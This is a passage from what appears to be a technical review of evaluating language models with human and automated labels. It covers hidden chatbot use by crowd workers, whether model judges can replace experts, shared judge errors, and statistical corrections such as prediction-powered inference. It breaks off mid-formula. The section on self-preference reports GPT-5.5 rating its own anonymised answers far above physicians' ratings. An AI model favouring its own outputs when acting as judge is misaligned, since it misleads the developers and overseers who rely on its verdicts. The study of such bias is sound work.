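Language models can also help people improve labelling rules they have written, each of which applies to many texts at once. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works this way and reports accuracy as good as or better than that of existing tools, in much less time. The tool sorts texts into categories, which is easier to do with rules than choosing the better of two answers. Still, the result suggests that *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found no time savings because people reviewed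 the model's suggestions one by one.

### Annotators who quietly use a model

All these safeguards assume that the developer knows when an annotator is using a model. But crowd workers can paste the task into a chatbot without telling anyone, and their supposedly human labels are then silver labels.

Estimates of how often crowd workers use AI go back to 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues studied Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who were paid to summarise texts. Later papers quote their estimate as either 33–46% or 30–40% of the workers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) collected newer data in July and August 2025, using a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. The study flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text out and pasted outside text in, or who pasted an answer to every open question.

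Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had about 50 people, so the true rate on Prolific could be from about 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model.

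Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written ones. This figure counts researchers, so it doesn't show what share of workers use models, and researchers who noticed no such answers may have missed them. Six of the 44 kept the answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 people whose survey responses the team analysed admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

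Nearly two thirds of the researchers who had noticed model use named unusually fast work as a sign of it. But in the drone survey, the flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Requiring a minimum completion time could therefore miss many model users and remove honest people who read quickly.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk didn't solve the problem either. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they flagged nobody in a group they had asked not to use AI, and four of the 50 people who received no such request. With so few people flagged, the difference may be due to chance, but the request is easy to add.

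Both studies concern written answers, while a preference label is usually a click. In the drone survey, only 67% of the flagged participants passed a simple multiple-choice reading test, compared with 91% of the others. Three commercial models answered the test correctly, so many of the flagged participants probably used a model only for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves. On such a platform, careless clicking may damage preference labels as much as hidden model use.

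Random clicks lower agreement between annotators, so the usual checks can detect them, but copied verdicts raise it. If an annotator and a judge are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, a label they agree on is right 90% of the time, but only 75% of the time if the annotator copied the judge's verdict. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for mixed human and AI labelling, warns that the usual methods treat this kind of agreement as strong evidence.

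Ordinary hidden questions won't catch someone who copies from a good model, because the model will usually answer them correctly. A developer could instead hide a few pairs on which popular models choose the wrong answer and careful people choose the right one. An annotator who passes the ordinary questions but repeatedly fails these is either copying or making the same mistakes as the models. The developer would need to replace these pairs as models improve, and should ask the annotator to explain a few choices before rejecting any work.

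## Can automated judges stand in for experts in specialised fields?

Some comparisons require expertise. A person needs medical training to choose between two answers about blood tests after bariatric surgery, and people with that training are hard to recruit. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, report that emails to 12,000 US physicians produced 149 completed surveys, a rate of 1.2%. A model judge would save most of that effort if its judgments were about as good as a physician's.

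### Agreement between experts as the yardstick

Experts disagree with each other, so we shouldn't expect an automated judge to agree with them every time. If two doctors each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and make independent errors, they will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge that agrees with each of them 68% of the time is then about as good as a doctor, and even a perfect judge would agree with each of them only 80% of the time.

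Agreement with experts is not a useful test of an automated judge when the experts barely agree with each other. If two doctors independently choose between two options and each is right 55% of the time, they agree 50.5% of the time, and a coin toss would match either of them almost as often. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises against testing a judge unless chance-corrected agreement between people is at least 0.2.

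Raw agreement can hide this problem. In the clinical study, two physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but Feng and colleagues count any two ratings within one point on a five-point scale as agreement. Two people who picked ratings at random would agree 52% of the time by that definition. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality and completeness, and only 0.09 for how easily an answer can be verified.

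### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the yardstick into a test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge. The test then has five steps:

1. Leave out one expert. On each item, measure how well that expert's label matches the labels of the others, and do the same for the judge. For categories, the measure is the share of the other experts who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the distance from their scores.
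2. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the expert, and ρ_expert, the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge. A draw counts towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_expert − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a stricter standard of proof to allow for the several comparisons.
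5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the experts.

The tolerance, ε, reflects the higher cost of experts, since a slightly worse judge may be worth using if it costs less. Suppose the judge does better than an expert on 20 items out of 100, worse on 25, and equally well on 55. Then ρ_judge is 0.75 and ρ_expert is 0.80. If ε is 0.2, the judge needs to score above 0.60, which it exceeds by 15 points. A judge exactly at the threshold would do this well only about 1% of the time, so the judge wins. If ε is 0.1, the threshold is 0.70 and the judge exceeds it by 5 points, which could easily be luck. A pass can therefore mean that the judge is a little worse than the experts, and it is hard to interpret unless the researcher states the tolerance.

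The test has another weakness on numerical scales. An expert's scores contain personal quirks, so a judge can come closer to the other experts by avoiding extremes. If the correlation between experts' scores is below 0.5 and their errors are independent, a judge that gave every answer the same average score would usually be closer to the other experts than the left-out expert would be. Researchers should check that this dummy judge fails the test before they trust a real judge that passes it.

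Calderon and colleagues tested six models, now old, on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Omar and colleagues, three of whom also developed the original test, ran a newer version with 18 models on 20 datasets. The newer version doesn't require the same people to label every item. Software repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement has to rise by less than a tenth of its original level. If agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and has to stay below 0.44, so agreement with the judge included has to stay above 0.56.

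Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The figure rises to 95, or 47%, if each model uses whichever of five prompts worked best. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because a judge with five attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Success depended mainly on the dataset, so a pass in one field is weak evidence that a judge will pass in another.

### Law exams

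*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used the original test to justify automated marking of law exams from the University of Zurich. Its judge takes the lowest of the scores given by GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, because some models mark too generously. Three experts with master's degrees in law independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10.

The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.70 and differed by about two points on average. Their weighted kappa was only 0.49, probably because some experts marked more strictly than others, which lowers kappa but doesn't affect the correlation. Because the experts' correlation was 0.70, a dummy judge that gave everyone the average score should fail.

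The real judge beat all three experts with no tolerance. It came closer than each expert did to the other two on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. These counts include no draws, although draws are likely on a scale like this, so the team may have counted draws as wins for the judge. Even if eight of its wins against each expert were draws, it would still have beaten two of the three and passed.

This is good evidence that the judge can do this particular job, but it relied on earlier work by experts. Professors had written model answers, and two lawyers on the team refined the judge's prompt in a pilot until they were satisfied with its marking. The prompt instructs the judge to look for the structure of the model answer and to penalise invented or incorrect statutes. The three experts received only brief instructions. With fuller ones, they might have agreed more and been harder for the judge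 to beat. The team also tested several other judges on the same 50 answers, so the results may overstate how well the chosen one performs.

### Marking against experts' criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) goes further in separating the expert's work from the judge's. In this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance. For each task, an expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't, with weights from −10 to 10. One negative criterion penalises an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code. The judge can apply it without knowing tax law, because the expert has already decided that the section is irrelevant.

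To choose a judge, the team had three models and two experts mark answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. At the benchmark's average of about 18 criteria per task, that is roughly 3,500 yes-or-no decisions for each marker:

| Marker | Average kappa with experts | Average F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
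| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two best judges score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on F1, so the two groups are probably about equal. The kappa of 0.59 between experts is lower than one might expect for criteria that are meant to be objective. If answers met half of the criteria, that kappa would correspond to about 80% raw agreement, so two experts would disagree on about one criterion in five.

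Automated judges can save a lot of expert labour. Testing 20 models once on all 19,356 criteria takes about 387,000 decisions, and Akyürek and colleagues ran every test three times. The experts only had to write and review the criteria once.

### Real clinical questions

Feng and colleagues took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, and had 149 physicians, each a specialist in the relevant field, compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specialists made 1,156 comparisons, each on five dimensions. The three general models then judged the same pairs without criteria or reference answers, and without being told which system had written each answer.

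The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but often ranked the other three differently. The study measures this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Four systems form six pairs, so five dimensions give 30 pairs to put in order. If there were no ties, the published averages correspond to these counts:

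| Judge | Average tau | Pairs ordered as physicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three together | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

The study doesn't report how well two groups of physicians would agree on the rankings, but it gives separate results for physicians with and without an OpenEvidence account. Those two groups put 25 of the 30 pairs in the same order (a tau of 0.67). So Gemini was only modestly worse at matching physicians' rankings than another group of physicians, while GPT-5.5 and the ensemble were much worse.

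Half of the 30 pairs involve OpenEvidence, which both groups of physicians ranked first every time. If Gemini also ranked it first every time, it ordered only 7 of the other 15 pairs correctly, about as many as expected by chance, compared with 10 for the two groups of physicians. Some of these pairs were nearly tied. For example, physicians put Claude ahead of Gemini on accuracy by less than one percentage point, so reversing them would not be a serious mistake.

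The judges also had only a short prompt and very little time to reason. OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians, although none of the authors works there and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company's involvement matters more for the claim that OpenEvidence is best than for the comparison of judges with physicians. The study gives strong reason not to use an untested judge to rank similar medical systems, but it doesn't show how a judge with good instructions would do.

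### Literature reviews and research reports

In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compared drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew. Some drafts came from people and the rest from nine AI systems. The team then had Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the comparisons, and measured how often it agreed with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2:

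| What the comparison was about | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

The judges agreed with each other about three quarters of the time on every question, even those where they often disagreed with the experts. The figures in the first column are slightly too low because a judge gets only half credit when the expert called a tie or rejected both drafts, but the gap on overall usefulness is still too large to ignore. On support for claims and research suggestions, the judge did as well as another expert, but only because the experts agreed so little with each other.

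Almost all of the difference between the judge's and the experts' overall rankings comes from the human drafts, which the experts ranked first and the judge ranked eighth out of ten. In the experts' decisive comparisons, AI systems beat the human drafts only 23% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 between judge and experts on overall usefulness, although their two published rankings give about 0.64. Without the human drafts, the correlation rises to 0.97. A developer could therefore have used the judge to rank the nine AI systems by the usefulness of their reviews and got nearly the right order, but the judge would have badly misled anyone asking whether AI reviews were as good as human ones.

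The comparison most favorable to automated judges comes from a small study in *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 10 pairs of AI-written research reports to 50 people recruited online and screened for a graduate degree and relevant expertise, with five people for each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, more often than participants agreed with each other (58%).

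With only 10 pairs, the judge's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so it may be no better than the participants. A judge can also agree with the members of a divided group more often than they agree with each other. If a group splits 70–30, two members agree 58% of the time, but a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a member 70% of the time. Since AI wrote every report, this comparison also couldn't have revealed a bias against human writing.

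### Shared errors and self-preference

Teams often use a panel of judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. This works if the errors are independent. For example, if three judges are each right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, they will all give the same verdict on about 40% of pairs, and these unanimous verdicts will be right 94% of the time.

Now suppose that all three share a blind spot, such as overrating polished prose, which makes them wrong on the same 20% of pairs. On the rest, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is still right 72% of the time overall, but the three are now unanimous on 78% of pairs, and only 74% of those verdicts are right. The panel looks more reliable because the judges agree more often, but a unanimous verdict is hardly more accurate than a single judge's. Adding more judges with the same blind spot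 cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 80%.

The figures from *LitReview Arena* look more like the second case. If two judges each agreed with the experts 60% of the time and erred independently, they would agree with each other on 52% of pairs, but the actual figure is about 75%. Zhao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judges share preferences that the experts don't have, perhaps for fluent and well-formatted text.

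One kind of shared error is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. In the clinical study, physicians gave GPT-5.5 the lowest ratings on all five dimensions, while GPT-5.5 rated itself much more highly, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. The answers carried no names, so hiding the source is not enough to prevent self-preference. A model may recognise its own style. It may also miss a mistake because it has the same gap in its knowledge as when it wrote the answer.

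This may also explain why the ensemble did worse than two of its members. Suppose physicians score a system 20 points below the others. Two judges score it 10 points below, and the third, which is the same model as the system, scores it 50 points above. The average puts the system 10 points above the others because the third judge's bias outweighs the more accurate scores of the other two.

A simple precaution is to exclude each judge from comparisons that involve its own company's models. In the clinical study, Gemini could have judged GPT-5.5 against Claude, and Claude could have judged GPT-5.5 against Gemini. Fan and colleagues instead take the panel's lowest score, so that a model can't raise its own score. Neither method helps if all the judges prefer AI text to human text.

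*PRBench* uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its judge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models lead the ranking. They may deserve to, but the kappa of 0.60 doesn't show whether they do, because *PRBench* pools the marks for GPT-5 and Claude answers before calculating it. Separate figures for the two models would show whether the judge marked GPT-5's answers more leniently than the experts did.

### Should experts write the criteria and leave the marking to judges?

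The results so far suggest that automated judges do better when experts have written down what a good answer contains. Judges did well on law exams and in *PRBench*, where they had such criteria, and worse on clinical questions and literature reviews, where they didn't. If the criteria explain the difference, experts should spend their time writing them, and judges should apply them.

The explanation is consistent with these studies, but they don't prove it, because they differ in their subjects, their judges and what they measured. Marking one criterion as met or unmet is also easier than saying which of two answers is better overall.

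Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing this. They kept the same judge but gave it examples of expert verdicts on similar drafts, along with research suggestions taken from human drafts. Its rank correlation with experts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for overall usefulness and from 0.43 to 0.84 for research suggestions. The expert material helped more than random examples did. But the judge and the experts had originally disagreed mostly about the human drafts, and the added suggestions came only from those drafts, so the judge may have learned to recognise human work more than to judge reviews in general.

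Other evidence counts against the explanation. Feng and colleagues cite work in which fixed criteria were much less accurate than direct comparisons, particularly in expert fields, because whoever writes the criteria has to guess in advance what will make an answer good. They also discuss a study by Vishwanath and colleagues in which 12 physicians scored answers one at a time against standard criteria. General models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say that the criteria caused the opposite result. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with business proposals, described earlier, the experts' written criteria usually made the model less accurate, which is also evidence against the explanation.

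Criteria may help most when they contain facts about the particular question, which would reconcile these findings. A judge given the criterion "Does not discuss Section 355" learns something the expert knows, whereas a judge given "Is innovative" still has to decide what the expert meant, and on such subjective tasks different experts may mean different things.

High agreement in marking also doesn't show that the criteria are right. In *PRBench*, an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria, but approving a list is easier than noticing what is missing from it. If an answer contains a dangerous error that nobody anticipated, all the judges and experts who mark by the list will correctly report that the answer meets the criteria. A more informative test would be to have two experts separately write criteria for the same 50 questions and see whether the two lists rank the models in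 the same order.

These projects give some idea of when research teams call on experts. Fan and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues used them at the start to describe a good answer, and again to check the judge on a small sample. Feng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues needed experts for every comparison because they wanted to measure expert opinion. The check is the quicker part. The median comparison in the clinical study took a physician 127 seconds, so three specialists comparing the same 100 pairs would need about 10 and a half hours in total.

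Those 100 pairs could also test the explanation directly. The three specialists would first choose the better answer in each pair without any criteria. The same judge would then decide every pair three times, with no criteria, with criteria written by a fourth specialist, and with criteria written by a model. If only the fourth specialist's criteria bring the judge's agreement with the three specialists to about the level of their agreement with each other, writing criteria is a good use of an expert's time. If the model's criteria work equally well, specialists would do more good by checking verdicts. Some pairs should include an answer written by a person, since the judge in *LitReview Arena* failed mainly on those.

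## How many human labels does a trustworthy automated score need?

Most evaluations report an average, such as the share of answers a judge passes or the share of comparisons a model wins. An escalation threshold limits errors among the verdicts left to the judge, but the average of those verdicts can still be wrong. Judging more answers doesn't help, because the average then converges on the wrong value. A calibration set of human labels can correct the average, and the number of labels needed depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict people's.

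### Correcting with the judge's error rates

A judge can pass a bad answer or fail a good one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, measure how often each happens on a calibration set. Write q_good for the share of good answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and q_bad for the share of bad answers that it fails (its specificity). If a share θ of all answers is good, the judge passes a share

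p = θ × q_good + (1 − θ)(1 − q_bad)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q_bad − 1) / (q_good + q_bad − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge passes 60% of answers, and on the calibration set it passes 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. The true share of good answers is then (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. Out of 1,000 answers, 571 are good. The judge passes 514 of those and 86 of the 429 bad ones, for a total of 600, which matches the 60% pass rate.

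The same judge would give 83% to a model that is right 90% of the time and 41% to one that is right 30% of the time. It underrates models whose true accuracy is above 67% and overrates those below that. It also shrinks differences, so a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as 7.

The correction adds uncertainty because people measured the judge's error rates on only a sample of answers. With 100 good and 100 bad answers in the calibration set, the 57% has a margin of error of about 7 points, even if the judge has scored millions of answers. But 200 randomly chosen human labels would give the same margin without any judge. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the share of good answers directly.

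Lee and colleagues give an example in which 200 labels narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points. The corrected score in that example is zero, so the lower half of the interval disappears. If the same judge passed 60% of answers, the corrected score would be 50%, and narrowing the interval to 10 points would take more than 600 labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

A statistical method from 2023, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the labels. It starts from the judge's average on all the answers and adds the difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

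corrected score = judge on all + (people on labelled − judge on labelled)

Suppose the judge gives 72% overall. On 400 randomly chosen answers, the judge gives 73% and people give 66%. The corrected score is 72 + (66 − 73) = 65%. This equals 66 + (72 − 73), which is people's average lowered by one point because the judge's scores suggest that the 400 answers happened to be slightly better than the rest.

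The second reading shows how to handle a weak judge, which is to trust only part of that adjustment:

corrected score = people on labelled + λ × (judge on all − judge on labelled)

With λ at 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ at 1 we get the original formula. To find the best value, write s for a person's label on an answer and j for the judge's. If people label n answers and the judge scores far more, the variance of the corrected score is

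[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, j) + λ² Var(j)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(s, j) / Var(j), and it then equals

(1 − r²) × Var(s) / n

where r is the correlation between the two sets of labels. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(s) / n, so n labels now do the work of n / (1 − r²). A correlation of 0.7 is worth about twice the labels, and 0.5 about a third more. The judge in the first example has a correlation of 0.71 with people. With this method, the 200 labels would give a margin of about 5 points instead of 7.

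If people and the judge pass similar shares of answers, fixing the weight λ at 1 multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r). A judge whose correlation r with the human labels is below 0.5 would then make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. In practice, software estimates λ from the labelled answers.

People more often report agreement than correlation. In comparisons where each side wins half the time, r is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

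| Agreement with people | Correlation | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.36 | 115 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 133 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 196 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 526 |

The first row is realistic for open-ended chat. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5's scores ranked pairs of answers to the same Chatbot Arena prompt in the same order as the reference scores 68% of the time, excluding ties. Using a judge at that level saves about one human label in eight.

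### A limit for the newest models

The conversion from agreement to correlation fails when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a model is right on 90% of questions and a judge passes every answer, the judge agrees with an expert 90% of the time, yet its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to 10 points in either direction. If it overrates one model and underrates another, it can reverse the ranking of two models whose true scores are nearly 20 points apart.

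Their main theorem is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

To see why, take 100 true-or-false questions, of which the model answers 90 correctly. The judge would also answer 90 correctly, and its verdict on the model is wrong wherever its own answer would be wrong. The value of the verdicts then depends on where the judge's ten errors fall:

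| The judge's errors fall on | Answers it passes | r² | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions the model got right | 80 | 0.44 | 180 |
| half and half | 90 | 0.20 | 125 |
| questions the model got wrong | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The first row is the best case, and its value rises towards 200 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. Shared errors bring real judges closer to the last row, which is the worst case.

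Uncorrected verdicts can reverse a ranking of models that are all better than the judge. Suppose the judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, model B gets those 80 right and 15 more, and both give the same wrong answers as the judge on the rest. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong and the shared wrong answers as correct, so it gives model A 95 and model B 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

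This matters most for new models because they are often better than any available judge in some respects, and developers want to know by how much. In tests with models that are now old, Dorner and colleagues found that automated judging cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

The limit depends on how often the judge marks answers correctly. A judge with an answer key, for example, can mark correctly far more often than it could answer the questions itself. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how well models recall obscure knowledge, had three graduate annotators check GPT-5.6 Sol's marking of four models. The models fully recalled the answer to only 35% to 44% of questions, while the judge's marks matched the annotators' 90% to 93% of the time. The theorem's condition doesn't hold here, and with a kappa of about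 0.85, each human label could be as informative as three or four labels without the judge.

Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol scored all four models 0.9 to 2.0 points too high. It still ranked them correctly because the errors were similar. Its error was largest on its own answers, but only slightly.

### Choosing the sample size

These formulas let a developer estimate the number of labels before buying any. For a win rate near 50%, and a judge that has scored a very large number of comparisons, the requirements are:

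| Margin of error | No judge | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 384 | 288 | 196 | 73 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 800 | 544 | 203 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,801 | 1,225 | 456 |

Leading models often differ by only a few points, so a team will usually need more than a thousand human labels to tell them apart unless its automated judge is excellent.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, adds the number of items that the judge scores. Write n* for the number of human labels the study would need without a judge and N for the number of judged items. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of labels people have to supply:

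n = N(1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²)

If n* is 200 and r² is 0.7, people need to label about 92 items when the judge scores 400, and 65 when it scores 2,000. Scoring five times as many items saves only 27 labels. However many items the judge scores, people must still label at least n*(1 − r²) of them, which is 60 here.

The developer has to estimate r² from a pilot study, and estimates from small pilots are unreliable. If the correlation is 0.7 in a pilot of 50 items, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.52 to 0.82. For the same n* of 200, the minimum would be between 66 and 145 labels. It's safer to plan for the lower correlation, which requires more labels, and stop early if the labels collected so far show a higher one.

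Kim also considers having people label more of the kinds of item that the judge predicts badly. In one example, 500 items are of a kind with an r² of 0.8 and 500 are of a kind with an r² of 0.3. The design that needs the fewest labels uses 33 for the first kind and 61 for the second, or 94 in total. The best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of 1 − r², so people label the second kind at about 1.9 times the rate of the first.

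Labelling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101 labels, so the 94-label design saves only 7%. In Kim's comparisons the saving never exceeds 12.9%, and it is barely 2% when the two values of r² are 0.6 and 0.3. Getting the allocation backwards wastes many more labels. A design with 150 labels on the first kind and 45 on the second uses 195 in total and is no more precise than the one with 94. A developer who isn't sure where the judge is weak therefore loses little by sampling evenly.

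Treating groups of items separately can matter more for the correction itself. Xu and Sun (2026) show in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that good and bad predictions can cancel out. If a judge's scores correlate positively with human scores on short answers and negatively on long ones, the overall correlation may be zero, and the best λ is then zero too. Their method applies the judge's correction only where its predictions are informative. The estimate is still unbiased because the method filters labelled and unlabelled items in the same way.

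### Fewer labels in exchange for some bias

With only a few dozen labels, an unbiased estimate can be too imprecise to be useful. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, therefore accept a small bias. They estimate the model's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, and keep the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to 30% when it treated answers separately by the judge's confidence, with the largest gains when there were few labels. Accepting some bias is reasonable for comparing versions during development, but a developer who publishes a score should probably prefer an unbiased estimate.

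Before using a judge, a team may want to check whether its scores correlate well enough with people's. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to choose the items for this check. It first measures how well the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores on the whole dataset. It then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the labeling budget allows, and people label only the one where that correlation is closest to the whole dataset's.

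Across 15 datasets, the method's estimates of the judge's reliability had an average error 18.7% lower than estimates from a random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. It relies on the assumption that a subset representative of how the judge compares with other models is also representative of how it compares with people, which is doubtful when all the models share a blind spot. The estimates can also be biased, a tradeoff the method makes for a smaller average error, so reusing the labels as a random sample for correcting scores would be risky.

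### Labels need known chances of selection

Prediction-powered inference assumes that people label a random sample. Many teams instead label answers that users complained about or that looked odd. Suppose the judge's score on 400 such answers is 60% and the human score is 40%. Subtracting the 20-point difference from the judge's overall score of 72% would give 52%. That is almost certainly too low, because the judge makes more mistakes on answers that users complain about.

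People can still label a larger share of the suspicious answers, provided that software selects answers at random with known probabilities. Suppose an automated judge reports low confidence in its scores for 2,000 of 10,000 answers and high confidence in the rest. Software sends people 10% of the first group and 2.5% of the second, so they label 200 answers from each. Their labels show that the judge's scores are 20 points too high on the first group and 3 points too high on the second. The right correction weights each error by its group's share of all answers, which gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4 points, rather than the 11.5 points given by a plain average.

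Kim's estimator does this for any set of probabilities. For each item, software predicts the human label from the judge's verdict. Write m for the prediction, y for the person's label and π for the probability that the item goes to a person:

corrected score = average of [m + (y − m) / π]

The second term applies only to items that people labelled. If π is 0.1, each labelled item represents ten items, so its prediction error counts ten times. The labels correct the predictions, so the average is right even if the predictions are poor, and better predictions only make it more precise.

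The same formula works when a judge escalates some comparisons to people. They label all of the escalated comparisons (π = 1) and perhaps one in ten of those the judge decided (π = 0.1). The average then covers every comparison, including the close ones that would otherwise be left out.

Public leaderboards have a similar problem because they often use earlier votes to choose which models to show. Suppose a model wins 80% of its comparisons with weak rivals and 40% of those with strong ones. With equal numbers of each, its win rate is 60%. If the site shows it against strong rivals nine times out of ten, its win rate is 44%. Bradley-Terry scores allow for the strength of opponents, but only as far as the formula fits people's choices. Where it doesn't, the pairs that visitors see most often have too much influence on the scores, and collecting more votes doesn't remove the distortion.

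In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide each vote by the probability that the site would show that pair of models at that moment. They add a judge's predictions for prompts nobody voted on, with a separate weight for each pair. If the predictions are useless for some pair, their weight shrinks towards zero.

They also prove that the site has to keep showing some pairs at random unless the judge is perfect, though a better judge reduces how much random sampling is needed. In simulations, the method cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision, but the team has not tested it on a live leaderboard.

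More precision would be useful. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the votes were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the first-place model.

### When the judge's errors change

A correction measured on one model may be wrong for another. The judge in the first example gives a model that is right 57% of the time a score 3 points too high, and a model that is right 90% of the time a score 7 points too low. Subtracting 3 points from the second model's score of 83% would move it further from the truth. The error-rate formula corrects both scores because it accounts for the share of good answers. Lee and colleagues choose it for this reason, despite its larger margin of error.

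But the formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time. The judge rejects 80% of A's bad answers but only 60% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more fluent. It passes 75% of B's answers. Correcting that with A's error rates gives 79%, so B appears 9 points better than A.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking for this with Youden's J, which is q_good + q_bad − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. The correction divides by J, so a low value magnifies every error.

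Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to multiple-choice biology questions. The judge's J was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. When error rates differ this much, a shared calibration set can make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value, and Fiedler found such a reversal. In mathematics the difference in J was smaller, and its interval, from −0.25 to 0.02, included zero but also differences large enough to distort the comparison. To find out whether two models can share calibration labels, a developer first has to label answers from both, which takes much of the labeling that sharing was meant to save.

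Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, take on the harder case of a new model for which there are no human votes at all. They assume that a judge chooses between models A and B according to

P(judge prefers A) = sigmoid(c × (θ_A − θ_B) + h)

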